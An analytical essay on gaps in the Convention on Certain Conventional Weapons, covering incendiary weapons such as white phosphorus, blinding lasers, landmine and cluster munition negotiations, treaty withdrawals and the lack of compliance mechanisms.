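Protocols III and IV both define a weapon by what its makers designed it to do, so they leave out weapons that cause the same injury but were designed for another purpose. Protocol III's limits on incendiary weapons therefore do not cover white phosphorus smoke shells, and Protocol IV's ban on blinding lasers does not cover rangefinders or dazzlers.

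### "Primarily designed"

Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon as a munition "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. The flame or heat must come from a chemical reaction of a substance delivered on the target. The protocol gives flame-throwers as one example, according to Human Rights Watch's *Memo to CCW Delegates*.

The word "designed" refers to the munition, not its use. If a gun crew fires a smoke shell to burn people, the shell's design stays the same. "Primarily" narrows the definition further, because a munition with several functions counts only if fire is the main one. The protocol gives no method for ranking the functions and leaves open whether the manufacturer's specification, the army's manual or the soldiers' habits should decide.

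Article 1 then makes two exceptions. The first is for munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as illuminants, tracers, and smoke or signalling systems. The second is for munitions that add fire to blast, penetration or fragmentation, as long as the fire is meant for targets such as vehicles and buildings and not specifically for people. An armour-piercing shell that sets a tank alight is therefore not an incendiary weapon, even if the crew burns to death.

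The exception explicitly includes smoke munitions, and governments that use them rely on it, although one could object that a white phosphorus shell makes its smoke by burning, so the fire is hardly incidental. The distinction between weapons designed primarily to burn and those that burn incidentally is easy to lose. Even *Incendiary Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the category without the word "primarily" and gives white phosphorus as an example of an incendiary substance.

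### The same burn under two rules

*Uncontrolled Burn*, which Human Rights Watch published with a Harvard law clinic in September 2026, reports that white phosphorus ignites on contact with oxygen, burns at about 815°C and gives off dense white smoke for about seven minutes. Armies use it to hide troops, mark or light up targets, and set fire to fuel and ammunition. A shell that bursts in the air scatters burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across. The burns can reach the bone, and particles left in a wound can reignite when someone removes the bandage. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover these munitions, because armies use them for their fire and smoke and not as a poison.

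Suppose an army fires two artillery shells at a command post in the middle of a village. One contains thermite, which burns at very high temperatures, and its makers designed it to start fires. The other contains white phosphorus, and its makers designed it to produce smoke. Both scatter burning material over the houses and injure the same number of people.

The thermite shell is an incendiary weapon, so Protocol III forbids the attack unless the post is clearly separated from the civilians and the army takes precautions. The smoke shell does not count as one, so the protocol does not apply to it, even if the commander chose it because it starts fires. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Incendiary Weapons Need For Stronger Law and a New Forum* (2025) calls the injuries from the two kinds of shell "similarly cruel".

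The general rules of humanitarian law apply to both shells, so a court could still find the smoke attack indiscriminate, or find that it harmed civilians too much for the military gain. But the judges would have to weigh what the commander knew and wanted, whereas for the thermite shell they could mostly rely on the type of munition and the position of the target.

### Fallujah, Gaza and Lebanon

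American forces used white phosphorus in the battle for the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004. The best evidence is an account by three artillery soldiers, published the next year in the US Army's journal *Field Artillery*. They had fired white phosphorus to drive insurgents out of trenches and holes, then high explosive to kill them, and called these "shake and bake" missions. The State Department at first claimed that troops had used the shells only for illumination. In November 2005 a Pentagon spokesman, Barry Venable, told the BBC that American forces had used white phosphorus "as an incendiary weapon against enemy combatants" and that this was legal.

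Venable had a good case under Protocol III, even though he called the shells incendiary weapons, the protocol's own term. The United States had not yet accepted the protocol, which in any case excludes smoke munitions and doesn't protect soldiers in the open from fire. Civilians in Fallujah also suffered from the weapons, according to *The CCW should review Protocol III to better protect civilians*, a statement by the British disarmament group Article 36.

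Human Rights Watch researchers interviewed survivors and doctors in Gaza after the war of 2008–09. On 4 January 2009, three Israeli shells containing white phosphorus hit the Abu Halima family's home and killed five people. On 15 January, more white phosphorus shells burst over the headquarters of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, injuring three people and burning $3.7 million worth of medical supplies. A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone called the use of white phosphorus in civilian areas "reckless". The mission accepted that international law did not ban white phosphorus, but recommended that states seriously consider banning its use for smokescreens.

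Israel at first denied using white phosphorus. In a July 2009 legal report, it argued that its forces had fired smoke shells to hide troops from anti-tank weapons, and that such shells are not incendiary weapons under Protocol III. In 2013 the military told Israel's High Court that it would stop using them in built-up areas, with two exceptions that it disclosed only to the judges.

The evidence from Lebanon comes mostly from photographs and videos. Human Rights Watch's *Incendiary Weapons Recent Developments and Use* (2023) verified videos of Israeli shells bursting over two rural places on the border on 10 October 2023, and over Gaza City's port the next day. By June 2024 the organisation had confirmed white phosphorus in at least 17 Lebanese municipalities. Human Rights Watch's *Incendiary Weapons* (2024) found unlawful airbursts over populated areas in at least five of them.

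To cover 2025 and 2026, Human Rights Watch turned to Ahmad Baydoun of TU Delft, a Dutch university, who analysed 11 videos and 31 photographs. He identified 22 incidents involving 33 munitions between March and May 2026, and matched 17 of the incidents to particular towns. The organisation checked his findings independently and used eight images to confirm that at least two shells had burst over homes in Yohmor on 3 March 2026. Baydoun's archive lists 286 bursts since October 2023, but the organisation has not verified his entries for 2023 and 2024.

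The Israeli military called the accusation about Gaza in October 2023 false. On Lebanon, it replied that it fires such shells to make smokescreens, not to start fires, and that they are therefore not legally incendiary weapons. It added that its procedures keep them out of densely populated areas, with certain exceptions. Videos can show where a shell burst and what it contained, but not why the gunners fired it.

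Critics often cite Fallujah and Gaza to show that the definition is too narrow, but Protocol III would not have bound the users in either place even with a wider definition, because the United States had not accepted the protocol in 2004 and Israel still has not. A wider definition would still have weakened the users' defence. Israel invoked the smoke exception although it was not a party, presumably because it helps a government argue that other states regard such shells as ordinary munitions.

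### From the air and from the ground

Protocol III also has a gap unrelated to purpose, because it restricts ground-launched incendiary weapons less than air-delivered ones. It bans the use of air-delivered incendiaries against any military target inside a concentration of civilians, such as a town or a refugee camp. An attacker may use ground-launched incendiaries against such a target if it is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to limit the harm. It is unclear how a target can be both inside a concentration of civilians and clearly separated from it, though a barracks surrounded by open ground in the middle of a city might qualify.

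| Weapon | Primarily designed to burn? | Attack on a military target among civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Napalm bomb dropped by an aircraft | Yes | Forbidden |
| Thermite dropped by a drone | Yes | Forbidden |
| Incendiary rocket fired from a truck | Yes | Forbidden unless the target is clearly separated and the attacker takes precautions |
| White phosphorus smoke shell | No | Protocol III does not apply |
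| Armour-piercing shell that also starts fires | No | Protocol III does not apply |

The negotiators had in mind the firebombing of cities in the Second World War and the napalm raids in Vietnam, where aircraft did most of the damage. The distinction between air-delivered and ground-launched weapons is harder to defend now, because a salvo of unguided rockets can spread fire more widely than a single guided bomb.

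Incendiary rockets have landed in Ukraine, but Human Rights Watch could not determine who fired them because Russia and Ukraine have the same types. Both sides have also used drones to drop incendiaries on the battlefield, including "dragon drones" that spray burning thermite as they fly. The protocol binds both countries, but it does not forbid burning soldiers in a trench away from civilians. It protects forests only until fighters use them for cover, so it seems to allow attacks on tree lines that hide troops.

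The protocol does ban attacking civilians with incendiary weapons, without exception. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Incendiary Weapons at the UN First Committee* (2025) reports that Russian quadcopters dropped incendiaries on civilians in Kherson in 2024, and that one attack destroyed two ambulances at a cancer centre. Russia denies targeting civilians. If the report is right, these attacks broke the protocol as it stands.

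The same statement accuses South Sudan's air force of killing at least 58 people with improvised incendiary weapons in March 2025. A device made to burn villages fits the definition because it is designed to burn. But South Sudan has not joined the Convention.

### The American reservation

When the United States accepted Protocol III in January 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons, whether air-delivered or ground-launched, against military targets in concentrations of civilians. It may do so when it judges that they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than other weapons, and it promised to take all feasible precautions.

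President Clinton had given the main reason in 1997, when he sent the protocol to the Senate. He wanted American forces to be able to attack targets such as biological weapons plants, where intense heat could destroy the germs and toxins. High explosives might instead spread them over the surrounding population.

More than a dozen states, most of them European, objected. Several considered the reservation incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose, and general treaty law does not allow such reservations. They argue that the protocol bans air attacks outright precisely so that commanders do not make this judgement themselves. An outsider can tell whether an attack broke the ban by knowing only which weapon struck and where, but under the reservation the outsider also needs to know what the commander expected other weapons to do.

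The American argument is reasonable for a germ laboratory, but the reservation is not limited to laboratories or to any other kind of target. The objections have probably had little practical effect, because the objecting states still treat the United States as a party, and the part of a rule covered by a reservation then usually does not apply between the two sides. Some lawyers, however, regard an incompatible reservation as void, which could leave the United States bound by the full ban.

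### "Specifically designed" to blind

Protocol IV bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their "sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second phrase makes Protocol IV stricter than Protocol III, because a government cannot defend a laser designed to blind by showing that its main purpose is something else. If Protocol III had similar wording and no smoke exception, a white phosphorus shell would be easier to classify as incendiary when its makers also intended it for burning fuel dumps.

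The definition of permanent blindness also narrows the ban. The loss of sight must be irreversible and uncorrectable, and vision must be worse than 20/200 measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read at 200 feet. Because the test uses both eyes, the American soldier who lost the sight in one eye in the Gulf War would not count as permanently blind if his other eye was healthy.

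The ban also covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Binoculars and gunsights concentrate light, so a weaker beam can injure someone looking through them. A laser built to blind only people using such devices falls outside the ban. Article 3 also exempts blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment.

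An army may own and use a laser rangefinder because its makers designed it to measure distance. If a gunner measures the distance to a tank and accidentally blinds a crew member, Article 3 exempts the injury. If he aims at a soldier's face to blind him, the rangefinder is still not a banned weapon, but he has probably broken Article 2, which requires parties to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use any laser system. Article 3 does not exempt this injury because the blinding is not incidental.

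Dazzlers, which are meant to blind only temporarily, are harder to judge because a soldier at a checkpoint may not know whether a driver is close enough to suffer permanent damage. An army could train soldiers to keep a minimum distance, or buy a device that reduces its power at close range. The ophthalmologist John Marshall argued in 1997 that rangefinders, target illuminators and anti-sensor lasers were still in effect weapons against people, because soldiers could aim them at an enemy's eyes. Article 2 partly addresses his objection, but only if someone can show that a soldier meant to blind or neglected a feasible precaution.

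Protocol III sets no rules like those in Article 2 for the munitions its definition excludes. An army that fires smoke shells over a town must still take the precautions that general humanitarian law requires to protect civilians, but the protocol adds no others.

### Purpose, effect or technical property

A treaty can define a weapon or an AI system by its purpose, its effect or a measurable property.

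| Definition by | What it covers | What it misses | What an accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Napalm bombs; lasers built to blind | Smoke shells that burn people; dazzlers that blind at close range | What the makers intended |
| Effect | Any weapon that causes the listed injury | Injuries below the threshold | That the injury occurred and this weapon caused it |
| Technical property | Weapons above a set limit, or containing a named substance | Designs just under the limit; substitutes | What a test of the weapon finds |

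A definition by purpose lets armies keep multipurpose equipment, which was one reason governments could accept the laser ban. An army's lawyers can also apply the definition before anyone uses the weapon. But the developer holds most of the evidence of a weapon's purpose. Norinco made its laser easy to classify by advertising the range at which it could injure the naked eye, but a company could sell the same device as a countermeasure against gunsights.

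Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Humanitarian Protections Protocol III Incendiary Weapons* (2011) describes the "primarily designed" test as too restrictive and calls for a definition that covers all incendiary munitions. Panama asked the 2021 review conference to define these weapons by their effects on people, regardless of purpose. Doctors can document burns without seeing a manufacturer's files, though they may struggle to tell which weapon caused the burns.

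Taken literally, an effects-based definition would cover far too many weapons. Explosive bombs burn people and tracer bullets start fires, so governments would insist on a threshold. Protocol I has one in its phrase "primary effect", but that wording might not cover a smoke shell whose main effect is smoke. An effects-based rule may also apply only after people have been hurt, unless governments test weapons beforehand.

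A technical limit is easier to check than a weapon's purpose. Amended Protocol II requires anti-personnel mines to give a mine detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron, and anyone with a mine and a detector can test that. But agreeing on the number is difficult. Mexico and Sweden's draft rule on bullets used letters as placeholders for its energy limits, and the conference never replaced them with numbers. A ban on shells containing white phosphorus would be easy to verify, but manufacturers could get around the ban by switching to red phosphorus, which also burns.

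Treaties can change a purpose test without abandoning it. Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 dropped "primarily" so that a government could not keep such a mine by assigning it another main purpose. Dropping the word from Protocol III would not be enough, because the smoke exception would remain. A smaller change would be to follow Article 2 of the laser protocol and require precautions with every munition that can cause serious burns. Armies could keep their smoke shells, and investigators could examine what a commander did to protect civilians without first proving the shell's purpose.

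### Who has blocked the discussion

The parties began to discuss white phosphorus at their annual meeting in 2010, after the war in Gaza. Protocol III had its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, but Russia then blocked the item's renewal, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2021 Ireland proposed informal consultations instead, but this proposal also failed to win consensus, largely because Russia opposed it. *UN General Assembly Should Respond to Global Concerns*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, blames "Russia and other opponents" without naming the others.

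Most states that want talks have asked for very little. At least 27 parties called for dedicated discussions between 2021 and 2025, while at least ten wanted to amend the law. *Working Paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2024), by Austria, Belgium, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and Switzerland, suggested that the parties consider whether they could clarify how the protocol treats munitions with combined effects. The nine states argued that consensus should protect vital national interests and not serve as a veto on discussion. Article 36 (2024) complained that some governments blocking these talks also insist that autonomous weapons should be addressed only in the CCW.

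The United Kingdom (2025) also asked for an open discussion, noting that no other forum deals directly with incendiary weapons. But that year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. At the review conference in November 2026, several countries proposed a year of dedicated talks, but a small number of opponents defeated the proposal. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch described this in Yeni Şafak's *HRW official says Israel's white phosphorus use violated international law* but did not name the opponents. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how parties carry out the Convention, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters in Anews.

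Even if the talks began, a new definition would also need consensus. Human Rights Watch therefore wants states to take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or to a separate conference.

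## Why did later protocols come out weak, or not at all?

States made separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after negotiations under the Convention produced less than they wanted. Within the Convention, negotiations on explosive weapons have had mixed results since 1995. The amended mines protocol of 1996 gave governments nine years to comply with its costliest rules, and Protocol V qualifies many of its duties with words such as "feasible". Talks on anti-vehicle mines collapsed in 2006, as did talks on cluster munitions in 2011.

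### The mines compromise of 1996

The original Protocol II let armies lay anti-personnel mines that metal detectors could not find and that stayed dangerous for decades. After talks on stricter rules broke down in Vienna, delegates met for another week in January 1996 and again from 22 April to 3 May, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996). They spent the January session on the technical rules, with a separate meeting for military experts.

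The main obstacle was the mines that armies already owned. Plastic mines are cheap and contain very little metal. Governments with large stocks, including China and Pakistan, did not want to modify or replace them quickly.

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* bans the use of undetectable anti-personnel mines, and of mines built to explode when a detector passes over them. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up must disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 of these mines is therefore allowed to leave up to 1,000 live after a month and ten after four months.

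Soldiers may still lay long-lived mines by hand, but only in areas that they mark, fence and guard, and they must clear the mines before they leave. The protocol excuses them from these duties if enemy action forces them out, which is when an army is most likely to leave a minefield behind. Its transfer rules also forbid parties from supplying any mines to armed groups.

A government could defer the rules on detectability and self-destruction for its older mines until December 2007, nine years after the protocol entered into force. China and Pakistan did so.

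Besides the delay, supporters of a ban objected that the rules protected civilians only if soldiers fenced, recorded and cleared their minefields during a war, and that the rules gave armies a reason to buy newer mines. About forty governments already favoured a complete ban when the conference ended, but they could not get one because the conference worked by consensus.

Canada invited governments to Ottawa in October 1996 to discuss a ban on anti-personnel mines. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the meeting by asking them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa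 treaty. It gives each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, though parties can ask for more time to clear them.

### Protocol V and the word "feasible"

The parties adopted Protocol V in 2003, eight years after the laser ban. Press reports sometimes claim, wrongly, that the Convention has produced nothing new for thirty years.

Protocol V covers abandoned munitions as well as duds, but not mines. In 2000 the ICRC proposed that those who use munitions should clear them or help others clear them, share information about them, and warn civilians. It also wanted to ban the use of cluster munitions against military targets in or near populated areas. Governments that used cluster munitions did not want that rule, and the parties agreed to negotiate only general measures for after a conflict. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, later called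 the result satisfactory to the United States.

The protocol's strongest duty, to mark and clear the remnants, has to be met only "as soon as feasible". It falls on whoever controls the land, so a bombed country has to remove its attacker's bombs. An attacker that does not control the land must help with money, equipment, experts or information, but only "where feasible".

Armed forces must record which munitions they used and where, "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After the fighting they must pass this information on, subject to their "legitimate security interests". Parties "in a position to do so" must also help care for victims, but each government decides for itself whether it is in that position.

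These words were probably needed to include the military powers, and they still have some force. A government that has kept no records at all would find it hard to argue that recording was impractical. But an outsider can seldom prove that a government could have done more.

The protocol's rules on older remnants are even weaker. The duties to clear and record do not cover munitions that were already in a country when the protocol took effect there. A country with older remnants may ask for help, and parties able to give it must do so "as necessary and feasible", whether or not they dropped the bombs. The United States therefore has no special duty under the protocol to clear the bombs it dropped on Laos during the Vietnam War. If the protocol had imposed such duties, the states that had bombed most would have faced the largest bills and could have blocked the text.

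Protocol V entered into force in November 2006, during the Third Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008), the ICRC's Peter Herby told delegates there that the protocol was the main achievement of the previous five years, but that the coming years would show whether it brought relief to affected communities. Handicap International, a charity, replied that years of work on the Convention had changed nothing for the survivors it works with.

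There is still little evidence of what Protocol V has achieved. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises a yearly survey by campaigners. That figure counts mines and remnants together, and many of the remnants are older than the protocol. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the Convention. Russia and Ukraine have both accepted the protocol, but its duties to clear remnants and share information begin only when active hostilities end.

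### Anti-vehicle mines

Anti-vehicle mines, which the Convention's documents call "mines other than anti-personnel mines" (MOTAPM), explode when a truck or tank drives over or near them. DefenceTalk's *US to Reduce Impact of Anti-Vehicle Mines* describes how they often lie along main supply routes, where they hold up relief and medical missions after a war. The Mine Ban Convention does not cover them, and the amended mines protocol regulates them only lightly.

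The United States was one of the first governments to propose a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. It had little to lose, because its own forces had stopped using undetectable mines of any kind in January 2005, according to *U.S. Urges Agreement To Restrict Deadly Anti-Vehicle Mine Use* (2006). Reaching Critical Will's *Landmines* reports that more than forty countries supported tighter controls.

The fullest draft came in 2005 from Markku Reimaa, the Finnish ambassador who coordinated the talks. The United Nations' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006) includes a revised version. Each mine would have had to meet the same eight-gram detectability standard as anti-personnel mines. Mines laid outside fenced or guarded areas would also have had to stop working after a time. Under the suggested standard, no more than 10% could fail to self-destruct within 45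 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. Governments could have deferred compliance with both rules for up to twelve years.

Opponents said these limits would weaken their defences for a small humanitarian gain. A mine that relief workers can find is also easier for an enemy to find, and a mine that expires after six weeks has to be replaced in a long siege. To meet this objection, the draft exempted mines inside fenced or guarded areas, but several governments still refused to agree.

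Reimaa's successor, the Brazilian ambassador Carlos Paranhos, offered the parties three options: making both rules binding, putting them in annexes that each state could accept or reject, or turning them into voluntary advice. Some delegations saw promise in the annexes, but others disliked optional rules inside an optional protocol. The annexes would have divided the protocol's members into those bound by both rules, one rule or neither, and states would then have had to use Article 7 to work out which rules applied between them in a war.

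The talks ended without agreement on 17 November 2006. Pakistan, China, Russia and Cuba had each submitted papers. Pakistan's delegate denied that a few reluctant countries were to blame and said that the conditions for consensus did not exist. He added that, in his country's experience, deminers did not need anti-vehicle mines to be detectable or self-destructing. China wanted more weight given to national security. India was disappointed that the parties could not even agree to start negotiations.

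Supporters made a political declaration instead. Denmark presented it on behalf of 21 states, and 25 had joined by February 2007, according to the United Nations' *Declaration on Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2007). They promised, as national policy, not to use undetectable anti-vehicle mines outside fenced or guarded areas, and to limit the active life and transfer of such mines.

The 25 signatories included the United States, Israel and South Korea, none of which belongs to the Mine Ban Convention. India did not sign the declaration but said it followed similar practices. Russia, China and Pakistan did not sign either, so the declaration mostly recorded what willing governments were already prepared to do. A government can also drop a national policy without notifying other states.

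The parties have not adopted a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. They agreed to examine the subject again in 2011, and experts discussed it in 2016, according to the *MOTAPM Meeting Report* (2016) by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. Governments could not even agree on what to call the weapons, and some insisted on "mines other than anti-personnel mines" (MOTAPM), as Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* recounts.

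### From Geneva to Oslo on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines.

At the 2006 conference, Ireland and five other parties asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules on cluster munitions, and 27 countries supported the request. The parties agreed only that experts should discuss the weapons the following June. Norway then announced that it would hold its own conference in Oslo. The American delegate replied that separate meetings would not produce widely applicable rules, because only the Convention included both the countries that made and used cluster munitions and those that wanted to restrict them.

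Norway's plan changed the American position. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* reports that the United States had not supported a negotiating mandate, but in 2007 asked for one within the Convention. The outside process's first success was to make a major user of cluster munitions willing to negotiate before there was any treaty text.

The Oslo talks went much faster. They began with 46 states in February 2007, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The convention bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring the weapons. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy enough, can find and attack a single target, and can destroy itself and switch itself off. American officials used this exemption to argue that the treaty's supporters had not given up all cluster weapons.

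### The protocol that fifty states refused

Negotiations inside the CCW continued, and in 2010 their chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, proposed a partial ban. The final draft, from 2011, would have banned the use, production and possession of cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. It would have let governments continue, for twelve years after they ratified, to use newer weapons that failed its safety standards, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*.

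The United States strongly supported the draft, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support. Pakistan called the 1980 cut-off arbitrary and discriminatory. The United States said the cut-off would ban more than two million of its weapons. Ukraine expected to give up more than 60% of its 700,000 tons. France, a party to the Oslo treaty, estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many stockpiled weapons as that treaty alone.

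Most of the opposition to the draft came from other members of the Oslo treaty. They objected that it allowed newer weapons with the same effects, and that owners were unlikely to use the oldest ones anyway. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of arms control, said that producers wanted a "seal of approval for continued use" in return for destroying old stocks. Austria, Mexico and Norway had submitted a rival text in July with fewer binding rules and no definition of cluster munitions, but the conference did not seriously debate it.

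On the last afternoon, 25 November, the American delegate proposed deleting the draft's references to use, hoping to answer the charge that the protocol authorised cluster attacks. After a 50-minute break to consider the changes, Costa Rica announced, for itself and 49 other states, that there was no consensus, because the new text would neither prohibit nor regulate "any form of use".

The president asked whether any party opposed the amended draft. Honduras said it was surprised by the question, since Costa Rica had just spoken on its behalf. Nigeria's delegate said the question could sound like a challenge to stand up to the United States. The president then removed the protocol from the final document, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011).

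Poland complained that fifty states were not even a majority. At least four of them, Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Sudan, were not yet parties and had no right to block anything. But under the consensus rule, a single party's objection would have been enough. The rule let a group of mostly small and medium-sized states stop nearly all the military powers, although critics usually describe it as a veto for those powers.

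### Was the draft worth having?

The choice divided the Oslo treaty's supporters. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the draft. Ireland saw value in binding the states that would not join the Oslo treaty, but only through a text compatible with that treaty, according to a government statement recorded by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2012). Switzerland wanted a protocol but thought the draft too weak.

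Supporters of the draft protocol argued that a weak rule was better than none. Israel's delegate pointed out that countries outside the Oslo treaty had only the general principles of humanitarian law to restrain them. France's delegate, Eric Danon, argued that the draft would not legitimise cluster munitions, just as a limit on polluting gases does not legitimise pollution below the limit. His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because parties to the Oslo treaty hoped to make every use of cluster munitions shameful, and a government accused of using them could have cited the protocol in its defence.

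The Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* welcomed the failure for this reason. American policy already went further than the draft in some respects. After 2018, it was to rule out cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The American delegation promised to keep following this policy, but the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017, which it could do because the policy was voluntary.

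Danon called the rejection a gamble that the Oslo treaty's stigma would restrain countries outside it. So far the stigma has not restrained enough of them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, and counts at least 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports evidence of new production in nine countries, including China, Israel, Russia and South Korea.

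The draft may not have prevented much of this. Iran and Myanmar are not parties to the CCW. A country that ratified the protocol in 2014 could have used substandard newer weapons until 2026, through the first four years of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The ban on older weapons was probably worth more than its opponents thought, because armies in a long war fire whatever ammunition they still have. But no inspectors would have checked that governments had destroyed their stocks of those weapons.

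### What the outside treaties gained and gave up

| | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1996 | 1997 | 2008 |
| Main rules | Limits on the use and transfer of mines | Ban on use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Ban on use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| Parties | 107 | 162 | 112 |
| United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | All are parties | All are outside | All are outside |
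| Withdrawals | None | Five | One |

The count for amended Protocol II is from March 2025, and the others are from late 2026. Human Rights Watch counts 124 members of the cluster munitions treaty because it includes twelve states that have signed but not ratified.

Weaker rules have not attracted more states overall. The Mine Ban Convention is far stricter than amended Protocol II, yet it has 55 more parties. Many governments were apparently willing to accept a total ban but had little interest in a technical compromise. The compromise did attract the large military powers, which own most of the weapons.

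Both outside treaties have changed what their members do. Parties to the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and 157 of the 162 report that they have none left, according to Human Rights Watch. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks they should have destroyed. Nobody has confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a party to the 2008 treaty since states adopted it. Some of these countries might never have used the weapons anyway, but members have destroyed stocks, which no CCW protocol requires them to do.

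The mine ban treaty has had much less effect on the powers that have not joined it. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, and campaigners also list Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and possibly the United States as recent users, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

### Leaving under threat

The outside treaties have also lost members. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. On 27 June that year, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Their withdrawals took effect six months later, and those of Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty in *Countries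 Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

All five border Russia, cited the threat from it, and left because they wanted to be able to use mines again. Finland's government said that leaving would let it add anti-personnel mines to its defences. Russia never joined the treaty, so these countries had agreed to give up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept, a risk they accepted when an invasion seemed remote.

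A country must give six months' notice to withdraw from the Mine Ban Convention, and the withdrawal cannot take effect while that country is at war. Ukraine therefore could not leave during its current war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, and it has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, some delivered by drone. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful. Its view is convincing, because the treaty bans the use of mines "under any circumstances", and the rule on withdrawal would be pointless if a country could suspend the ban in wartime.

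Fear of attack does not always lead governments to leave the Mine Ban Convention. Lebanon joined it on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025.

No state has left the CCW, but its mines protocol, amended Protocol II, is less strict than the Mine Ban Convention. A government that feels threatened can keep its anti-personnel mines and lay them on its border without breaking the protocol. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Convention are still parties to the protocol, as are Russia and Ukraine. If Finland or Poland lays anti-personnel mines again, it will still have to follow the protocol's rules on detectability, fencing and self-destruction.

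## Who checks whether parties keep the rules?

The Convention has no inspectors. If Finland or Poland lays mines on its border again, no outsider will have the right to inspect the fences around the minefields. Parties do not have to declare how many restricted weapons they own. No body investigates alleged breaches, and a party that suspects another has no formal procedure for bringing a complaint. Governments report on their own compliance and have promised to consult each other about problems.

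The 1980 text had even fewer provisions on compliance. As Mathews points out, it did not require parties to write the rules into field manuals or to prosecute anyone who broke them. Additional Protocol I, finished only three years earlier, required manuals, legal advisers and criminal trials for grave breaches.

### What an inspector could look for

Rules on use are hard to verify in peacetime. An inspector who counted the napalm bombs in a depot would learn nothing about compliance, because owning them is legal. The breach happens when an army drops them on a town, and inspectors can seldom reach the town until the fighting has moved on. Many of the rules also depend on what a commander knew and which precautions were feasible. The ICRC (1994) argued similarly that a breach would be much easier to establish if a protocol banned a type of mine outright than if it only constrained soldiers'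 behaviour.

Inspectors could still check a fair amount before a war. They could read the military manuals and the criminal code, check that a metal detector can find a sample of new mines, and test whether enough scatterable mines destroy themselves on time. The fences around a peacetime minefield are easy to inspect, and export records might show whether anyone has sold blinding lasers. Declared stocks would later help investigators match fragments to an owner, unless both sides have the same weapons, as with the incendiary rockets in Ukraine.

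### A committee proposed too late

Belgium, France, West Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands proposed a consultative committee of experts at the 1980 conference. The working group on the general treaty discussed the proposal on 1 October, nine days before the conference adopted the Convention. According to the United Nations record, several delegations supported it, but others said they had received it too recently to take a position. Canada, Italy and Japan joined the sponsors. On the last day the conference only "took note" of the text, according to the United Nations final report.

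The complaint about timing was fair, but delegates settled harder questions in those nine days, including when the treaty would enter into force. The proposal's narrow support probably mattered more. Neither superpower sponsored it, and neither did Mexico or Sweden, which had pushed hardest for limits on weapons.

### What the mines protocol kept

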